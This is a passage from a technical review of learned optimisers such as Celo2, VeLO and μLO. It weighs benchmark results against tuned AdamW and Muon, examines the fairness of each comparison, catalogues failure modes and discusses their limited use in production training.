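| Simple design with μP | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The benefit of μP for learned optimisers is clear, since the versions without it came last at both widths. Their advantage over AdamW is less certain. Thérien and colleagues tried more than 500 combinations of AdamW settings for each task, but only at a width of 1,024 and for 1,000 steps, then used the selected settings for much wider models and longer runs. AdamW's rank worsened as the models grew, as one would expect if its learning rate no longer suited them. The researchers acknowledge that they lacked the resources to retune it at every width. Adam with μP is a fairer comparison at the largest widths, and the learned optimisers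 still ranked ahead of it.

The μP versions also trained networks with 16 layers instead of 3, and kept reducing the loss for 25,000 steps, 25 times as long as in meta-training. The theory behind μP covers only width, so it does not explain these two results. The tests measured only training loss, so they do not show whether the resulting models were better on new data.

### Celo2 on large models

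Celo2 provides a harder test of generalisation because it was meta-trained only on four small classifiers of tiny images. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky used the optimiser to train language models with up to 1.3 billion weights, about a million times as many as in meta-training. It remained stable and reached a lower loss than AdamW and VeLO at the largest size.

AdamW may have been at a disadvantage there. The best learning rates in the paper are:

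| Model | Celo2 | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million weights | 0.000464 | 0.01976 |
| 124 million weights | 0.0002 | 0.0048 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |

AdamW's learning rate falls by a factor of 24 between the last two rows. The final value comes from the original GPT-3 recipe for a model of that size, and the researchers took their AdamW settings partly from earlier work. Tuning improved the GPT-3 recipe considerably for a smaller model, so a higher rate might have narrowed the gap at 1.3 billion weights.

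The comparison with Muon is more informative, because one version of Celo2 differs from Muon only in using the learned network in place of momentum. On the model with 124 million weights, this version finished with a loss of 3.3559 and Muon with 3.3564. That difference of 0.0005 is a sixth of the smallest improvement that Wen and colleagues counted as meaningful when tuning. The standard version of Celo2 finished with a slightly higher loss than Muon, 3.3679. Celo2 had a lower loss than Muon for most of the run, but that matters little if the run continues to the end.

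Celo2 also trained a vision transformer on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, compared with at most 2,000 in meta-training. It did better than tuned AdamW and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps.

On three Atari games, Celo2 roughly matched AdamW over five random seeds, while VeLO stopped improving at a much lower score. AdamW did best with a learning rate of 0.001 in all three games. This was the highest rate tested, so a higher one might have done better. However, AdamW's scores matched those from earlier work. The results are encouraging because reinforcement learning has much noisier gradients than image classification, and the data change as the agent improves.

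### ELO and the limits of scale

Celo2 performs better when it is meta-trained with ELO, which combines long runs with imitation of a hand-designed optimiser. In the latest version of their paper, Huang and colleagues report that Celo2 trained this way beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. At 1.3 billion weights, it still beat AdamW and the original Celo2 but lost to Muon.

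The test was fairly even-handed. The researchers tried each optimiser with seven learning rates and four values of weight decay, although they chose the weight decay at 124 million weights and reused it at 1.3 billion. They conclude that their learned optimisers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones. This version of Celo2 learned by imitating Muon and improved on it at the smaller sizes, but the improvement disappeared at the larger scale.

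Their ImageNet results give the validation accuracy of two standard image classifiers, averaged over three seeds:

| Optimiser | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Simple learned optimiser | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Simple learned optimiser with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

On ImageNet-V2, a separate set of test photographs, Celo2 with ELO also beat AdamW by 0.6 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 2.6 for the vision transformer. The researchers did not test Muon on images.

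The language-model results in this section mostly compare loss at the end of pre-training, but the model with the lower loss isn't always more useful. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) trained models of 60 million weights with Muon and with AdamW, fine-tuned them on mathematics, and compared how much they learned and how much they forgot. Muon always gave the lower pre-training loss. Its models were also better after fine-tuning when pre-trained on 2.4 billion tokens, but AdamW's were better with enough additional pre-training data. Nobody has reported this test for a learned optimiser.

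### A conflicting result from KAIST

In October 2026, Choi and colleagues at KAIST compared their own optimiser, which recombines past gradients, with VeLO, Celo2 and μLO on 12 small tasks. This is the most independent test of Celo2 so far, because the Celo2, μLO, ELO and PyLO papers share an author, Eugene Belilovsky. Choi and colleagues used Adam with a fixed learning rate of 0.001 as the reference, and also tuned the standard optimisers separately for each task.

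| Optimiser | Average gain over fixed Adam |
|---|---|
| KAIST optimiser | 5.3% |
| VeLO | 4.5% |
| Momentum, tuned | 3.7% |
| Adam, tuned | 2.9% |
| AdamW, tuned | 2.8% |
| μLO | 0.4% |
| Celo2 | −6.0% |

VeLO was the weakest optimiser in the Atari tests, but here it did better than every tuned standard optimiser. Celo2 did worse than Adam with no tuning.

Two tasks account for Celo2's poor average. On BERT-Tiny, a language model with 4.4 million weights, its loss was 5.16, against 3.78 for Adam. On a vision transformer for CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 15.9 per cent, against 25.4 per cent for Adam. Without these two tasks, Celo2 would have been 0.4 per cent ahead of Adam on average.

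Poor tuning probably explains much of Celo2's failure on the vision transformer. Choi and colleagues ran it with a constant learning rate of 0.001, which was the highest rate tried in the Celo2 paper's tests and generally too high. The best rate there for a vision transformer on ImageNet was 0.000046, about a twentieth as large, with a schedule that lowered it to zero.

The missing schedule matters especially for Celo2 because Celo2 rescales every update to a fixed size. If a weight moves by 0.001 at every step, its average distance from the best value cannot fall below 0.0005. Adam's steps are usually smaller than its learning rate. The version of Muon in the Celo2 paper multiplies its updates by 0.2 to match Adam's typical step, so at the same nominal learning rate, Celo2 may move the weights about five times as far as Adam does.

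The nine graph tasks fit this explanation. They used the same constant rate, and Celo2 beat Adam on all six tasks with 100-step runs but lost on all three with 500-step runs. The longer runs also used a different dataset, so their length may not be the cause of the losses.

The failure on BERT-Tiny is harder to explain. Celo2 did have a decaying schedule there, and it used the learning rate that had worked best for a language model with 30 million weights. That rate may not suit a much smaller model that learns to fill in missing words. Model size could also matter in other ways, because the language models on which Celo2 succeeded all had at least 30 million weights, while the KAIST models had 7 million or fewer. Running Celo2's usual seven learning rates on BERT-Tiny would show how much of the gap is due to tuning.

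Choi and colleagues also tested which learned optimiser works best without tuning, whereas Moudgil and colleagues tested which works best with it. Finding good AdamW settings for the vision transformer took 17 runs and 7.5 GPU-hours, while meta-training the KAIST optimiser took 0.87 GPU-hours. But the tuned AdamW reached 33.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 31.2 per cent for the KAIST optimiser. None of the tuned standard optimisers used a conventional decaying learning rate, which might have improved their results further.

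The largest test of the KAIST optimiser provides no evidence that it scales. On BERT-Base, which has 110 million weights, the optimiser and Adam both reached a loss of 7.41. The KAIST optimiser reached 3.46 on the far smaller BERT-Tiny, so neither BERT-Base run trained the model properly.

### How the failures show

| Failure | Example | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Training for longer than in meta-training | The optimisers without μP, meta-trained for 1,000 steps and run for 25,000 | The loss never fell on a vision transformer, became unstable on a language model, and diverged after 8,000 steps on a simple classifier |
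| Wider models | The simple design without μP, above a width of 2,048 | Values inside the network grew rapidly, and the loss diverged |
| An unfamiliar kind of task | VeLO on Atari games | The score levelled off early |
| Overfitting | Learned optimisers on ImageNet, with the image changes that suited AdamW | Validation accuracy was lower than with stronger changes |
| Wrong number of planned steps | VeLO on AlgoPerf | Training settled early on a poor solution or ran out of time |

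Long runs can fail without warning. The simple classifier would have passed a test five times as long as the meta-training runs and still diverged later, so the only safe test is a run of the intended length.

Problems with width usually show much sooner. Thérien and colleagues measured how far the inputs to each layer's activation functions moved from their starting values. In wide networks without μP, these changes grew rapidly within the first 500 steps. Ordinary Adam had the same problem even earlier, so it is not specific to learned optimisers.

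Overfitting is easy to miss because the training loss looks good. In the ImageNet tests, AdamW worked best with four random changes, such as distortions, to each training image. The learned optimisers needed six, and AdamW got worse with that many. A benchmark that uses the same number for every optimiser will therefore favour either AdamW or the learned optimisers. Huang and colleagues tuned the number separately for each optimiser.

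### Use in production training

There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a major commercial model with a learned optimiser. Wen and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that developers still used AdamW for most large-scale pre-training, with the notable exception of Kimi K2, a language model developed in China and trained with a variant of Muon. Companies do not always disclose their methods, so some may have used a learned optimiser without reporting it.

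Janson and colleagues write that researchers seldom use even VeLO. They blame the extra time per step, the lack of a simple way to share trained optimisers, and the fact that VeLO was available only for JAX, while about 70 per cent of the field uses PyTorch. Their library removes some of these obstacles. It also lets users easily add a conventional learning-rate schedule and weight decay, which substantially improved the learned optimisers in some tests.

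Hand-designed optimisers are also getting easier to use. According to *Towards Guided Descent*, Muon is the most practical choice for large-scale pre-training with little tuning, and AdamW remains highly competitive when well tuned. AdamW has also produced leading results in AlgoPerf's self-tuning track, which tests VeLO's main selling point, the ability to work without tuning by the user.
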